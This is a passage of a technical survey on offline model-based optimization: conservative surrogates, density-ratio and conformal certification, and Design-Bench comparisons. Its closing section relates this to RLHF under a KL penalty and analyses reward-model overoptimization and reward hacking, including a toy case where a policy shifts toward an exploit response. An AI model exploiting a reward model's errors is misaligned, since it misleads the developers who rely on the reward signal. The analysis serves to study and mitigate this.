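That agreement is encouraging, but the judge learned from the same data as the surrogate. If the two models' errors have the same spread and a correlation of ρ, then when the surrogate overestimates a design by 3.2, the judge will overestimate it by 3.2ρ on average. This bias would disappear if the errors were independent, but at a correlation of 0.8 it would still be 2.6. The COMs penalty reduces some shared errors by lowering predictions where its own search goes, but it doesn't add new information. In the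 straight-line example, COMs with the best α learn a line with a slope of 0.2, which still ranks x = 10 above x = 2.

The three settings in the test also affect distance only indirectly. A judge that shares the first surrogate's errors is most likely to fail when used to choose the number of ascent steps, because more steps keep raising the scores that both models predict. Dao and colleagues did not use the judge for that choice, so their result doesn't show that a second surrogate works for choosing when to stop.

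### Reweighting designs that were measured

Statistical methods instead use the surrogate's errors on measured designs to estimate how a setting's proposals would score. The method in *Reliable Algorithm Selection for Machine Learning-Guided Design* (Fannjiang and Park, 2025) starts from a list of candidate design algorithms, which can include one algorithm at several penalty strengths. The engineer specifies what would count as success for a whole set of designs, such as at least 10% of them scoring above some threshold. The method returns the candidates that it predicts will meet this requirement.

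It builds on prediction-powered inference, a way of combining many predictions with a smaller number of measurements. Let s(x) be 1 if the surrogate predicts that design x will pass the threshold and 0 otherwise, and let hᵢ be 1 if held-out design i actually passed. An estimate of this kind for the proportion of proposed designs that will pass is

mean of s over the proposed designs + mean over the held-out data of w(xᵢ) × (hᵢ − s(xᵢ))

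The first term is what the surrogate predicts, and the second corrects it using errors on measured designs. The weight w is the density ratio:

w(x) = probability of proposing x / probability of x in the held-out data

The more often the algorithm would propose a measured design, the more weight that design gets. The reweighted data then serve as a substitute for a sample of measured proposals. This works because a design's score depends on the design, not on how the engineer chose it.

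Suppose 900 of 1,000 held-out designs are common and 100 are rare, and optimizing with a bold setting would produce 30% common designs and 70% rare ones. Dividing each type's new share by its held-out share gives weights of 0.3/0.9 = 0.33 for common designs and 0.7/0.1 = 7 for rare ones. The surrogate predicts that every rare design will pass and no common one will, so it estimates a pass rate of 70%. In the held-out data, 40 of the 100 rare designs pass and no common ones do. The correction is therefore 0.1 × 7 × (0.4 − 1) = −0.42, which lowers the estimate to 28%.

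The standard error of this estimate is about 5 percentage points, so the setting comfortably meets a 10% requirement. If only 1% of the held-out designs were of the rare type, each would have a weight of 70. The estimate would still be 28% on average, but its standard error would be 17 points, and the engineer couldn't be confident that at least 10% of the designs would pass. Testing several settings requires stronger evidence for each, because if enough settings are tested, one will look good by luck.

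Fannjiang and Park prove that, with high probability, every candidate setting the method returns is successful, provided the density ratios are known. If no candidate is successful, the method returns an empty list, whereas the procedures described earlier always return a setting, even if every candidate is poor. An engineer could use the least conservative setting on the list, or treat an empty list as a reason not to build anything.

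Calculating the density ratios exactly requires knowing both probabilities. In the fluorescent-protein experiment by Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues, the training proteins were drawn with equal probability from a set of 8,192, so the ratio is 8,192 times the probability of proposing the protein. For a dataset assembled from many old projects, the engineer must estimate the ratio with another model, and the guarantee does not cover errors in that estimate. Fannjiang and Park report that their method worked in simulated protein and RNA design tasks with both known and estimated ratios.

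Plain gradient ascent is also a problem because it turns each starting design into one specific new design, and for continuous variables the ratio at that design is infinite. The engineer would need to use a search that draws designs at random from a known distribution, or add random noise to the final design of each ascent.

### Why the guarantee weakens away from the data

The penalty strength determines how much the measured designs can reveal. Suppose the search draws designs as in the fluorescent-protein experiment, with probability proportional to

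(probability in the data) × exp(b × predicted score)

where a larger b again means a bolder search. The density ratio is then exp(b × predicted score) divided by its average over the data. The effective sample size, (Σᵢ wᵢ)² / Σᵢ wᵢ², is roughly the number of equally weighted designs that would give the same precision. If predicted scores over the data are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, this number is a fraction exp(−b²) of the held-out set.

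| b | Rise in average predicted score | Effective size of 10,000 held-out designs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 7,788 |
| 1 | 1 | 3,679 |
| 2 | 2 | 183 |
| 3 | 3 | 1.2 |

When the average prediction is raised by three standard deviations, the dataset provides only about as much evidence as a single measurement. The true score may still be improving, but the dataset is no longer enough to confirm it. These methods are therefore much better for validating cautious settings than bold ones, and a setting that fails to pass may still be good.

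Offline MBO usually aims to beat the best measured design, but a success threshold above the best measured score is particularly hard to verify. No held-out design has passed such a threshold, so every hᵢ is 0. If the surrogate also predicts that none of the held-out designs will pass, the correction is zero, and the estimate is just the surrogate's prediction for the new designs. A valid procedure has to allow for errors that the held-out data could not reveal, so it will usually return an empty list.

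### Certifying individual designs

A batch can be successful on average and still include designs not worth building. Choi's *Conformal Candidate Certification for Offline Model-Based Optimization* computes a lower bound for each proposed design after the search has finished, and keeps only those whose bound exceeds a target. It uses conformal prediction, which uses past errors to construct an interval without assuming that the surrogate is correct or that the errors are normally distributed.

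As an example of such a weighted bound, suppose the surrogate's errors (predicted minus actual value) on nine held-out designs were −0.3, −0.2, −0.1, 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 1.5. The engineer wants a lower bound on a new design's actual value that holds with 80% probability.

If the new design comes from the same distribution as the others, its error is equally likely to take any of ten places in the ranking. The procedure gives a weight of one tenth to each known error and the last tenth to the possibility that the new error is larger than all of them. Eight tenths of the weight lies at or below 0.4, so the bound is the prediction minus 0.4.

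If the search favours unusual designs, the shares are proportional to the density ratios instead. Suppose the new design and the held-out design with the error of 1.5 are both unusual and have the same weight, while the other eight designs each have a weight of 1.

| Weight of the two unusual designs | Share reserved for a larger error | Amount subtracted | Bound if the prediction is 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
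| 1 | 10% | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 17% | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 28% | Unlimited | None |

At a weight of 5, the reserved share alone exceeds the permitted 20%, so no finite bound is valid. The same effect produced the infinitely wide intervals in the virus-shell experiment by Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues.

Choi does not need to train a separate model of the density ratio. Maximizing the predicted score with an entropy term, which rewards a spread of designs, produces a proposal distribution with the exponential form used above, so the weights can be computed from the surrogate's predictions. The certificate therefore depends on the regularization. A weaker penalty means a larger b, more uneven weights and lower bounds. An engineer could raise b until too few designs still pass the target. This method requires the search to draw from that exponential distribution, which a gradient search stopped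 after 50 steps would not do.

Conformal bounds hold on average over datasets and randomly drawn proposals. They may not hold for proposals that an engineer selects because of their bounds, which is why the pessimistic guarantee required every bound to hold at once. If 1,000 proposals have 90% lower bounds and only 200 of those bounds pass the target, the 100 or so bounds that are too high could all be among those 200, and half of the selected designs would perform worse than their bounds. Keeping the error rate low among the selected designs requires a further correction for selection.

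A certificate can also cover a whole batch. *ConfHit*, a framework for generating molecules, tests whether a batch contains at least one hit at a confidence level the user chooses. It then shrinks the batch where possible while keeping that guarantee. Like the other methods, it weights historical molecules by density ratio so that they represent the generated ones. A batch guarantee can hold even when no individual molecule could be certified. For example, if 20 designs each had an independent 15% chance of success, there would be a 96% chance that at least one succeeds.

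### The same problem in offline reinforcement learning

In offline reinforcement learning, an engineer must similarly choose among policies trained with different amounts of conservatism without trying any of them. Density ratios are useful there too, because the recorded actions often include ones that a new policy would take. But the ratios multiply over a sequence of decisions. If a new policy is twice as likely as the recorded one to take each of ten actions, the ratio for the whole sequence is 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Offline MBO avoids this multiplication because it involves only one decision, but the chosen design is usually not in the recorded data.

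Qi and colleagues note that theoretical work on reinforcement learning and related problems suggested that offline tuning should not work at all. These worst-case results, like the two curves that agree on every measurement, don't rule out a procedure doing well on tasks that suit its assumptions. Qi and colleagues' tests on four robot and materials tasks are evidence that such tasks exist. Even so, they list the difficulty of tuning among the reasons purely offline optimization may not be enough and will eventually need some real tests.

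Very few tests might be needed. In the one-variable example, the true score at x = 4 is 0 on one curve and 3.6 on the other. With noise of 0.1, a single measurement there would be enough to tell which curve is correct, while 200,000 measurements inside the data range could barely distinguish the two.

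## Do elaborate conservative methods beat well-tuned simple ones?

In a fair test, conservative methods and simpler ones use the same dataset, propose the same number of candidates, and are not tuned on the ground truth. Most published comparisons come close to this, but they run the simple method for the same number of steps on every task, even though the step count is its main control on how far designs move from the data. Conservative objective models (COMs) also use fixed settings, but their penalty adapts to each task during training through a threshold τ.

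### What the gradient-ascent baseline needed

Earlier papers reported poor results for gradient ascent on an ordinary regression surrogate. In Design-Bench, Trabucco and colleagues got reasonable results from it on most tasks by rescaling the scores and the continuous design variables and, as in COMs, multiplying the step size by √d, where d is the number of design variables. Raw scores run from below 1 for DNA binding to several hundred for Ant Morphology, so without rescaling, a step size that suits one task would be far off for another. On Hopper Controller, gradient ascent did 1.4 times worse without rescaling.

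The search can also use an ensemble of five networks trained on the same data, climbing either their average prediction or their lowest one. Climbing the average raised the best score from 1.035 to 1.586 on Hopper Controller and from 0.293 to 0.445 on Ant Morphology, but it required training five networks instead of one.

An engineer could add a simple safeguard to the baseline by reserving one of the 128 places for the best measured design. On Ant Morphology, this would guarantee a score of at least 0.565 instead of 0.293, and it would hardly lower scores on tasks where ascent works well.

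### The Design-Bench scores

The other simple method that did well was CMA-ES, an evolutionary search. It draws designs from a normal distribution, keeps those with the highest predictions, refits the distribution to them and repeats. Trabucco and colleagues judged plain ascent and CMA-ES each competitive with more complex methods on four of the eight tasks. The table gives the best score among 128 proposals, averaged over eight runs, with the standard deviation across runs. The standard error of each average is about a third of that.

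| Task | Best visible | Plain ascent | Ensemble average | CMA-ES | COMs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TF Bind 8 | 0.439 | 0.977 ± 0.025 | 0.986 ± 0.012 | 0.953 ± 0.022 | 0.945 ± 0.033 |
| TF Bind 10 | 0.467 | 0.657 ± 0.039 | 0.645 ± 0.018 | 0.670 ± 0.023 | 0.629 ± 0.039 |
| NAS | 0.436 | 0.433 ± 0.000 | 0.433 ± 0.000 | 0.985 ± 0.079 | 0.459 ± 0.139 |
| Superconductor | 0.400 | 0.518 ± 0.024 | 0.499 ± 0.017 | 0.465 ± 0.024 | 0.439 ± 0.033 |
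| Ant Morphology | 0.565 | 0.293 ± 0.023 | 0.445 ± 0.080 | 1.214 ± 0.732 | 0.944 ± 0.016 |
| D'Kitty Morphology | 0.884 | 0.874 ± 0.022 | 0.892 ± 0.011 | 0.724 ± 0.001 | 0.949 ± 0.015 |
| Hopper Controller | 1.000 | 1.035 ± 0.482 | 1.586 ± 0.454 | 0.604 ± 0.215 | 2.056 ± 0.314 |

The COMs scores for the two DNA tasks come from the raw scores in the Design-Bench paper, because the paper's table of normalized scores conflicts with its raw scores. For TF Bind 8, the table lists 0.973, but the raw score and the original COMs paper both give 0.945. For TF Bind 10, the table lists 0.730, which would put COMs ahead of every other method, but the raw score converts to 0.629, slightly behind plain ascent.

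The normalized table has a similar error for model inversion networks (MINs), which learn to generate a design from a desired score. The MINs entries for Superconductor, Ant and D'Kitty repeat the ensemble-average row and contradict the raw scores, so readers should disregard them. On the eighth task, ChEMBL, the order of the methods differs between the raw and normalized scores, so the task can't be used to rank them.

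COMs clearly beat plain ascent on the two robot-shape tasks. Plain ascent clearly wins on Superconductor, where it leads by 0.079, more than five times the standard error, and it is slightly ahead on both DNA tasks. On Hopper Controller, COMs score about twice as high as plain ascent, but the ensemble closes just over half of that gap.

Both methods did badly on neural architecture search (NAS). Plain ascent's best and median proposals both scored 0.433 in all eight runs, so the search appears to have failed. Bayesian optimization on a surrogate scored highest, at 1.079, followed by CMA-ES at 0.985. Neither has a conservative term. The best method designed for offline problems scored 0.717.

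CMA-ES also had the highest average on Ant Morphology, but its standard deviation was 0.732 and its median proposal scored −0.045, worse than any robot in the full dataset. It might produce an outstanding robot or one that barely moves. COMs are more dependable, since they beat the best visible design on all seven tasks in the table, though only narrowly on NAS. Plain ascent did so on four.

### How one task shaped the average

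The original COMs paper by Trabucco and colleagues reports an average score of 0.985 over seven tasks, against 0.852 for the next best method, the ensemble average. Those seven tasks include two that Design-Bench later dropped: GFP, which involves designing a fluorescent protein, and UTR, a genetic sequence that controls gene expression. On most tasks good scores are below 1, so the 2.056 on Hopper Controller has a large effect on the average. Removing tasks changes the comparison:

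| Method | All seven tasks | Without Hopper | Without Hopper and Ant |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMs | 0.985 | 0.807 | 0.779 |
| Ensemble average | 0.852 | 0.730 | 0.787 |
| Plain ascent | 0.750 | 0.704 | 0.786 |

Without Hopper Controller, COMs' lead over the ensemble shrinks from 0.133 to 0.077, and MINs come almost level with COMs at 0.799. Without Ant Morphology as well, both versions of gradient ascent are slightly ahead of COMs. COMs' whole advantage over gradient ascent therefore comes from these two tasks. If plain ascent could fall back on the best measured design, its average without Hopper Controller would rise from 0.70 to 0.75, about halfway to COMs.

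Hopper Controller can reasonably be left out because its dataset's recorded scores differ from those the benchmark's simulator gives the same controllers. In *Generative Pretraining for Black-box Optimization*, Mashkaria, Krishnamoorthy and Grover (2023) compared the two sets of scores and excluded the task. The highest recorded score is 1,361.61, but the highest simulated score is 786.79, or about 0.55 on the normalized scale. The surrogate therefore learns from different scores than the benchmark uses to evaluate its designs.

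The COMs result stands despite the mismatch, because the simulator scored every method's proposals and COMs did best. But evaluation noise also affects the comparison. The benchmark runs each proposed controller once, then reports the highest of 128 results. If all 128 controllers were equally good and the noise were normal, the highest result would exceed their true score by about 2.6 standard deviations of the noise. This is the optimizer's curse occurring in the evaluation, and it favors batches of controllers with more variable results.

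### The typical proposal

Supporters of conservative methods can reply that the best of 128 proposed designs is the wrong measure for an engineer who can test only a few. The median proposals show how far this is true.

| Task | Best visible | Plain ascent, median | Ensemble average, median | COMs, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TF Bind 8 | 0.439 | 0.609 | 0.616 | 0.497 |
| TF Bind 10 | 0.467 | 0.474 | 0.471 | 0.465 |
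| NAS | 0.436 | 0.433 | 0.433 | 0.287 |
| Superconductor | 0.400 | 0.476 | 0.469 | 0.386 |
| Ant Morphology | 0.565 | 0.134 | 0.187 | 0.519 |
| D'Kitty Morphology | 0.884 | 0.509 | 0.748 | 0.885 |
| Hopper Controller | 1.000 | 0.092 | 0.243 | 0.375 |

The reply is strongest for the robot tasks. On D'Kitty, COMs beats plain ascent by 0.075 when judged by the best proposal and by 0.376 when judged by the median. The median also varied less between runs for COMs (0.003) than for plain ascent (0.200). On TF Bind 8 and Superconductor, however, plain ascent's median proposal is also better than that of COMs. Judging by the median makes the differences between tasks larger, but neither method wins overall.

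Only six of the 3,200 controllers in the Hopper Controller dataset have a normalized score above 0.5, so most of the 128 starting designs were already below that. The low medians on this task therefore don't prove that the searches made their starting designs worse.

The number of candidates alone can determine which method wins. Suppose each proposal from a bold method has a 2% chance of scoring 1 and otherwise scores 0, while every proposal from a cautious method scores 0.6. If each method is judged by its best candidate, the bold method averages 0.02 with one candidate, overtakes the cautious method at 46, and averages 0.92 with 128.

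Trabucco and colleagues tested COMs with budgets from 1 to 128 candidates. On Hopper Controller, COMs came close to their best score with 55 candidates, while plain ascent needed about twice as many to reach its best score, which was lower. But small budgets don't always favor COMs. In one-proposal tests by Yao and colleagues, COMs did much better than plain ascent on D'Kitty but far worse on the Branin function.

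Supporters can also point out that COMs stay stable as the number of steps grows. That helps someone who has no rule for when to stop, but it doesn't show that COMs would beat plain ascent stopped at a good point.

How a paper combines results across tasks matters as much as the percentile it reports. Mashkaria and colleagues reran the Design-Bench baselines on seven tasks, with 256 candidates on all but one. They report both average scores and average ranks among eight methods, where a lower rank is better.

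| Summary over seven tasks | Plain ascent | CMA-ES | COMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score, best proposal | 0.638 | 0.840 | 0.720 |
| Average rank, best proposal | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| Average score, median proposal | 0.478 | 0.466 | 0.522 |
| Average rank, median proposal | 4.3 | 3.4 | 3.8 |

COMs come first of these three only on the average score of the median proposal. Ranks ignore the size of each difference, so a narrow win on TF Bind 8 counts as much as a large loss on Ant. Average scores do reflect size, but one extreme result can dominate them. Mashkaria and colleagues propose BONET, which generates new designs by continuing sequences of designs sorted from low to high scores. They describe its average score of 0.772 as the best, but CMA-ES averages 0.840 in the same table, mostly because of an erratic 1.436 on Ant.

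### Comparisons up to 2026

Two more papers tested both plain ascent and COMs. *Offline Model-Based Optimization by Learning to Rank* (Tan, Xue and colleagues, 2025) compared 22 methods on five tasks. *Black-Box Optimization From Small Offline Datasets via Meta Learning with Synthetic Tasks* (Fadhel, Tran and colleagues, 2026) compared ten methods using only the lowest-scoring 1% of each dataset. Each cell below gives the best score for plain ascent, then for COMs.

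| Task | Trabucco and colleagues | Mashkaria and colleagues | Tan and colleagues | Fadhel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant Morphology | 0.293 / 0.944 | 0.340 / 0.949 | 0.273 / 0.916 | 0.734 / 0.908 |
| D'Kitty Morphology | 0.874 / 0.949 | 0.906 / 0.948 | 0.853 / 0.949 | 0.831 / 0.705 |
| Superconductor | 0.518 / 0.439 | 0.504 / 0.423 | 0.510 / 0.460 | not tested |
| TF Bind 8 | 0.977 / 0.945 | 0.981 / 0.964 | 0.969 / 0.953 | 0.782 / 0.438 |
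| TF Bind 10 | 0.657 / 0.629 | 0.659 / 0.654 | 0.646 / 0.644 | not tested |

The first three sets of results agree closely, so the pattern isn't an accident of one set of runs. The three sets aren't fully independent, because Mashkaria and colleagues used the Design-Bench code with its default settings. The benefit of ensembles on Ant did not recur. Averaging five networks raised the score by 0.152 in the original study, but an ensemble average gained only 0.033 in the tests by Tan and colleagues.

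Of their 22 methods, 16 were designed for offline optimization, and nine of those have a worse average rank than plain ascent. Plain ascent ranks high on some tasks (fourth on Superconductor, sixth on TF Bind 8) and low on others (21st on Ant, 19th on D'Kitty). Its average rank is 11.6, compared with 9.5 for COMs. The September 2026 comparison by Qian and colleagues found a similarly small gap.

The best average rank, 2.2, belongs to RaM, the ranking method that Tan and colleagues introduced and that Lyu and colleagues later included in their Branin test. It has no conservative term. It builds 10,000 lists of 1,000 designs each from the dataset. One version uses a loss called ListNet, which converts the measured scores in a list to shares:

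share of design j = exp(yⱼ) / Σᵢ exp(yᵢ)

The loss converts the predictions into shares in the same way and penalizes the difference between the two sets. Scores of 0, 1 and 2 become shares of 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67. Predictions of 5, 6 and 7 give the same shares, so an error that raises every prediction equally doesn't change the loss. After training, RaM rescales the predictions and runs ordinary gradient ascent.

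RaM scored 0.949 on Ant, level with COMs. The ranking loss can explain very little of this. When Tan and colleagues added that loss and the rescaling of predictions to the plain-ascent baseline, the baseline's score rose only from 0.273 to 0.280. The remaining gain must come from other parts of the method, such as the lists or the search settings. On continuous tasks, RaM takes 200 steps of size 0.001. At a slope of 1, these would move a design by 0.2 in total, while a single COMs step on Ant would move it by 0.39. If short steps explain the result, a simple method can match COMs on Ant, the task on which their reputation most depends, just by moving designs a shorter distance.

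Across nine methods and five tasks, switching to the ranking loss raised 37 of the 45 average scores, left six unchanged and lowered two. Most of the gains were smaller than the variation between runs, but their consistency suggests a real benefit. Tan and colleagues also tested whether a surrogate's accuracy on withheld, higher-scoring designs predicted the quality of its proposals. The rank correlation between the two ranged from −0.57 to 0.24 over five tasks. A measure based on ordering did better, from −0.09 to 0.52, but neither was reliable enough for an engineer to choose a surrogate, even with access to the withheld designs.

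The small-data results reverse the order of plain ascent and COMs. In tests by Fadhel and colleagues, plain ascent scored higher than COMs on five of six tasks, three of which involved designing RNA sequences. Its average rank was 5.17, against 6.08 for COMs and 4.00 for Bayesian optimization on a surrogate. The best method, OptBias, averaged 1.33. It trains on artificial functions resembling the data, then adapts to the real measurements, and it doesn't penalize unfamiliar designs.

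To choose starting designs for the searches, Fadhel and colleagues used the surrogate to rate the unlabelled designs in the full dataset, then picked 128 at random from the top 256. The searches started from these designs rather than the poor ones used to train the surrogates, so a method could score well by returning a good starting design. COMs scored 0.438 on TF Bind 8 with no variation over four runs. The best visible sequence in the full dataset scores 0.439, so the COMs search may never have moved from its starting sequences.

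Plain ascent also scored 0.734 on Ant with 1% of the data, more than twice its score with the full dataset in the other studies. Using less data probably didn't make the surrogate more accurate, but better starting designs, shorter steps or a flatter surrogate could each explain the improvement. The COMs lead on Ant fell from about 0.6 to 0.17, so much of the usual gap depends on how researchers set up the baseline.

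### Results that did not reproduce

Mashkaria and colleagues could not reproduce the published results of two 2021 methods on the latest version of Design-Bench. One, by Fu and Levine, trains several models to estimate how uncertain each prediction is. The other, robust model adaptation (RoMA) by Yu and colleagues, regularizes the surrogate to make it more reliable away from the data. When Tan and colleagues ran RoMA, it had the worst average rank of all 22 methods (18.3) and scored below plain ascent on four of five tasks.

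Changes to the benchmark may be partly responsible. Trabucco and colleagues note that their scores differ from those in earlier papers because they standardized the datasets. The amount of data available to the methods also seems to differ between versions. The Design-Bench paper describes removing the top 40% of the 25,009 Ant designs, which would leave about 15,000, but Mashkaria and colleagues list 10,004. A method tuned on one version may lose its lead on another even if the original experiment was sound.

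### What the judges reward

Some tasks can't separate the methods. On GFP, eight of ten methods scored either 0.864 or 0.865, although they search in very different ways. The judge is a neural network trained on measured proteins, and its predictions may level off near that value. On UTR, all ten methods scored between 0.684 and 0.707, and the judge's ranking of held-out sequences agreed only moderately with the measured ranking (rank correlation 0.64). Trabucco and colleagues dropped both tasks from Design-Bench for this reason, but they are two of the seven tasks in the COMs average.

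Superconductor, the clearest win for plain ascent, also has a learned judge, a random forest. The forest predicts by averaging the scores of training examples, so its prediction can't fall below the lowest training score. Far outside the data, the prediction stays constant as a design moves further out. The forest also scores impossible formulas, such as one with a negative amount of an element. A search that goes too far therefore loses less under this judge than it might in a laboratory, which could make plain ascent look better than it is.

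The robot tasks may have the opposite bias. The simulator is exact, but a robot's speed also depends on the neural network that controls its legs. Trabucco and colleagues trained that controller on small random variations of the standard robot, with a standard deviation of 3% of the design range for Ant and 1% for D'Kitty. A robot with very different legs might run well with a controller trained for it, yet score badly with this one. Staying close to familiar designs would then improve scores partly because of the controller the benchmark uses.

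Each bias favors the method that won, so the benchmark may exaggerate both the advantage of COMs on robots and the advantage of plain ascent on superconductors. Measuring any exaggeration would require evaluating the designs in a different way. For Ant, researchers could retrain the controller for each proposed robot. For Superconductor, they could score the same proposals with a different type of model, or make a few of the materials.

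Kim and colleagues list inaccurate judges among the main limitations of scientific design tasks. Of the 20 tasks in their table for biology, chemistry and materials, 12 use a learned model as the ground truth. They recommend Ehrlich functions instead, which Stanton and colleagues introduced in 2024. These formulas imitate features of real biological sequences, including mutations whose effects depend on one another and sequences that are not viable. Because a formula gives the exact score, a method can't score well by exploiting the judge's errors. Researchers can also be sure that a solution exists. However, Kim and colleagues acknowledge that success on synthetic tasks may not carry over to real problems.

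### The parallel in offline reinforcement learning

Simple methods have also caught up with complicated ones in offline reinforcement learning. In *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Fujimoto and Gu started from TD3, a standard algorithm for agents that can practise. They added a penalty on the squared difference between the policy's action and the recorded one, and normalized the data. The new policy maximizes the average of

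λ × predicted value of the policy's action − (policy's action − recorded action)²

where a larger λ means less caution. This method, TD3+BC, matched much more complex ones on standard benchmarks. Tarasov, Kurenkov and colleagues took the idea further in *Revisiting the Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023). Their version, ReBRAC, adds choices that papers often treat as minor details, such as deeper networks and larger training batches. Across 51 datasets, it performed best overall among methods that don't use ensembles.

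Both methods keep a conservative penalty, so their success is evidence against complexity but not against conservatism. COMs are the closest equivalent in offline MBO, since they need only one network and one extra loss term. CbAS and MINs are more elaborate because they train separate generative models, and both had a worse average rank than COMs and plain ascent in the tests by Tan and colleagues.

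*A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025), by Jackson, Berdica and colleagues, reports that supposedly offline methods often rely on extensive, undocumented trials in the real environment to choose their settings. Their evaluation protocol counts those trials and reports performance for a stated tuning budget. Design-Bench could do the same by letting every method, including plain ascent, try the same number of settings and reporting the score at each number. The score for one setting would show what an engineer who can't test anything could expect, and the score for ten would show how much of the COMs lead on Ant remains after tuning the baseline's steps.

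## Comparison with reward optimization under a KL penalty

Developers of language models face a similar problem when they train a model to give responses that people prefer. People compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and a reward model learns to predict their choices. Under the usual assumption, response y beats response y′ with probability

exp(r(y)) / (exp(r(y)) + exp(r(y′)))

so a response whose reward r is one point higher wins about 73% of comparisons. Developers then train the language model to produce responses with a high predicted reward r̂, a procedure known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The reward model is the surrogate, and people's actual preferences are the ground truth.

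To stop training from exploiting the reward model's errors, developers usually add a penalty for moving away from a reference model, such as the language model as it was before this stage. Let π₀(y) be the probability that the reference gives response y, and π(y) the probability under the model in training. The KL divergence is

KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π₀(y))

and training maximizes

(average of r̂ under π) − β × KL(π‖π₀)

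where β is the penalty strength.

### The best policy for a given β

The solution has a simple form:

π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r̂(y)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. To prove it, take logarithms, which gives r̂(y) = β log(π*(y)/π₀(y)) + β log Z. Substituting this into the objective turns it into

β log Z − β × KL(π‖π*)

as *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) also shows. The first term doesn't depend on π, and a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so π* is the best choice. The fluorescent-protein experiment, Beckham and Pal's separate density model with weight w, and Choi's certificates all use this exponential form, with 1/β as the weight on predicted score.

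Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, one of which exploits an error in the reward model.

| Response | Predicted reward | True reward | Reference probability | Probability at β = 1 | Probability at β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.02 |
| Good | 1 | 1 | 0.19 | 0.37 | 0.25 |
| Exploit | 2 | −2 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.73 |

At β = 1, the average true reward rises from 0.17 to 0.27, with a KL divergence of 0.15. At β = 0.25, the divergence is 3.12 and the average true reward falls to −1.20, although the average predicted reward rises to 1.71. Each extra point of predicted reward multiplies a response's relative probability by exp(1/β), which is 2.7 at β = 1 and 55 at β = 0.25.

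### Best-of-n sampling

A simpler method leaves the language model unchanged. Best-of-n sampling draws n responses from the reference and returns the one with the highest predicted reward. If no two responses tie, its KL divergence from the reference is

log n − (n − 1)/n

The formula doesn't depend on the reward model. If u is a response's percentile by predicted reward, from 0 to 1, the selected response has density n uⁿ⁻¹ at u. Averaging the logarithm of that density gives log n + (n − 1) × (−1/n).

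The divergence is 3.86 nats for n = 128 and only 10.0 nats for n = 60,000. With ties, the formula gives an upper bound, and *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) uses it as one.

Best-of-n sampling keeps the candidate that the reward model scores highest, so a larger n can make the result worse. Best-of-128 therefore differs from the 128-candidate budget in Design-Bench, where the winner is chosen by ground truth and an extra candidate can never lower the score.

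### The 2022 overoptimization curves

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) provides the standard measurement of how far this optimization can go. Human judgments would have been too expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, in place of people. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. Finally, they optimized GPT-3 models against the proxies, by best-of-n and by reinforcement learning (RL), and scored the results with the gold model.

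The gold reward rose and then fell. With d = √KL, they fitted these curves to the change in gold reward R:

best-of-n: R = d(a − c × d)

RL: R = d(a − c × log d)

The constants a and c depend on the method and the proxy. With a = 1 and c = 0.25, the best-of-n curve is d − 0.25d², which is the true score from the earlier one-variable example with d in place of x. It peaks at a KL divergence of 4, or about n = 147. By these formulas, the gain falls back to zero at 4 times the KL divergence of the peak for best-of-n and at about 7.4 times for RL. The RL formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it can't hold for very small changes.

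Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000. They also found that c shrank smoothly as the proxy grew, and that proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. RL used far more KL than best-of-n, both while the gold reward rose and while it fell, so they advise against using KL to compare methods.

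They set β to zero in all but one of the RL experiments. In that one they varied β and found that a stronger penalty stopped the model's movement away from the reference sooner, much like early stopping, but did not measurably change the gold reward at a given distance. It did raise the proxy reward at a given distance, so the proxy overestimated the gold reward by more. They caution that the result may be sensitive to other training settings, and their RL algorithm, PPO, already limits how much each update changes the model. The finding agrees with the straight-line example, where a penalty and early stopping gave exactly the same designs.

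Because the best policy determines the reward up to a constant, direct alignment methods can train the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the RL curve also fits these methods, using GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold reward. The best-of-n curve, a quadratic in d, fitted about as well, so it's unclear from these data which formula is right.

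*iADD* (2026) tested a KL penalty for fine-tuning an image generator. The penalty reduced reward hacking, but the penalized version had lower diversity at equal reward, and lower reward at equal diversity, than the paper's own method without a penalty.

### When the reward model's errors have heavy tails

A lot can go wrong even when the KL divergence is small. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the predicted reward as true reward plus error and studies how often extreme errors occur. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than any exponential, as with 1/t³. The paper proves that if the predicted reward is heavy-tailed under the reference, some policies have an arbitrarily high predicted reward at an arbitrarily small KL divergence.

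The construction makes the predicted reward exceed t with probability 10/t, which raises its average by about 10 or more. The table shows the KL divergence this requires.

| Threshold t | New probability of exceeding t | KL if the original probability is 1/t³ | KL if it is exp(−t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00001 | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

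In the heavy-tailed case, the policy almost always behaves like the reference but rarely produces a response with an enormous predicted reward. If that high prediction is due to error, the average true reward hardly changes.

Light-tailed errors are much less dangerous if they are independent of the true reward. Kwa and colleagues state that the true reward then grows without limit as β falls, if it has no upper bound. Their printed proof assumes this conclusion in one step, but a direct argument works when the tails are light enough for a best policy to exist at every β. The factor exp(r̂/β) splits into one factor for the true reward and one for the error, so the policy favors high true rewards exactly as it would without the error. If both parts are normal with variance 1, the average true reward is 1/β, which equals √KL. It rises like the early part of the 2022 curves but never falls.

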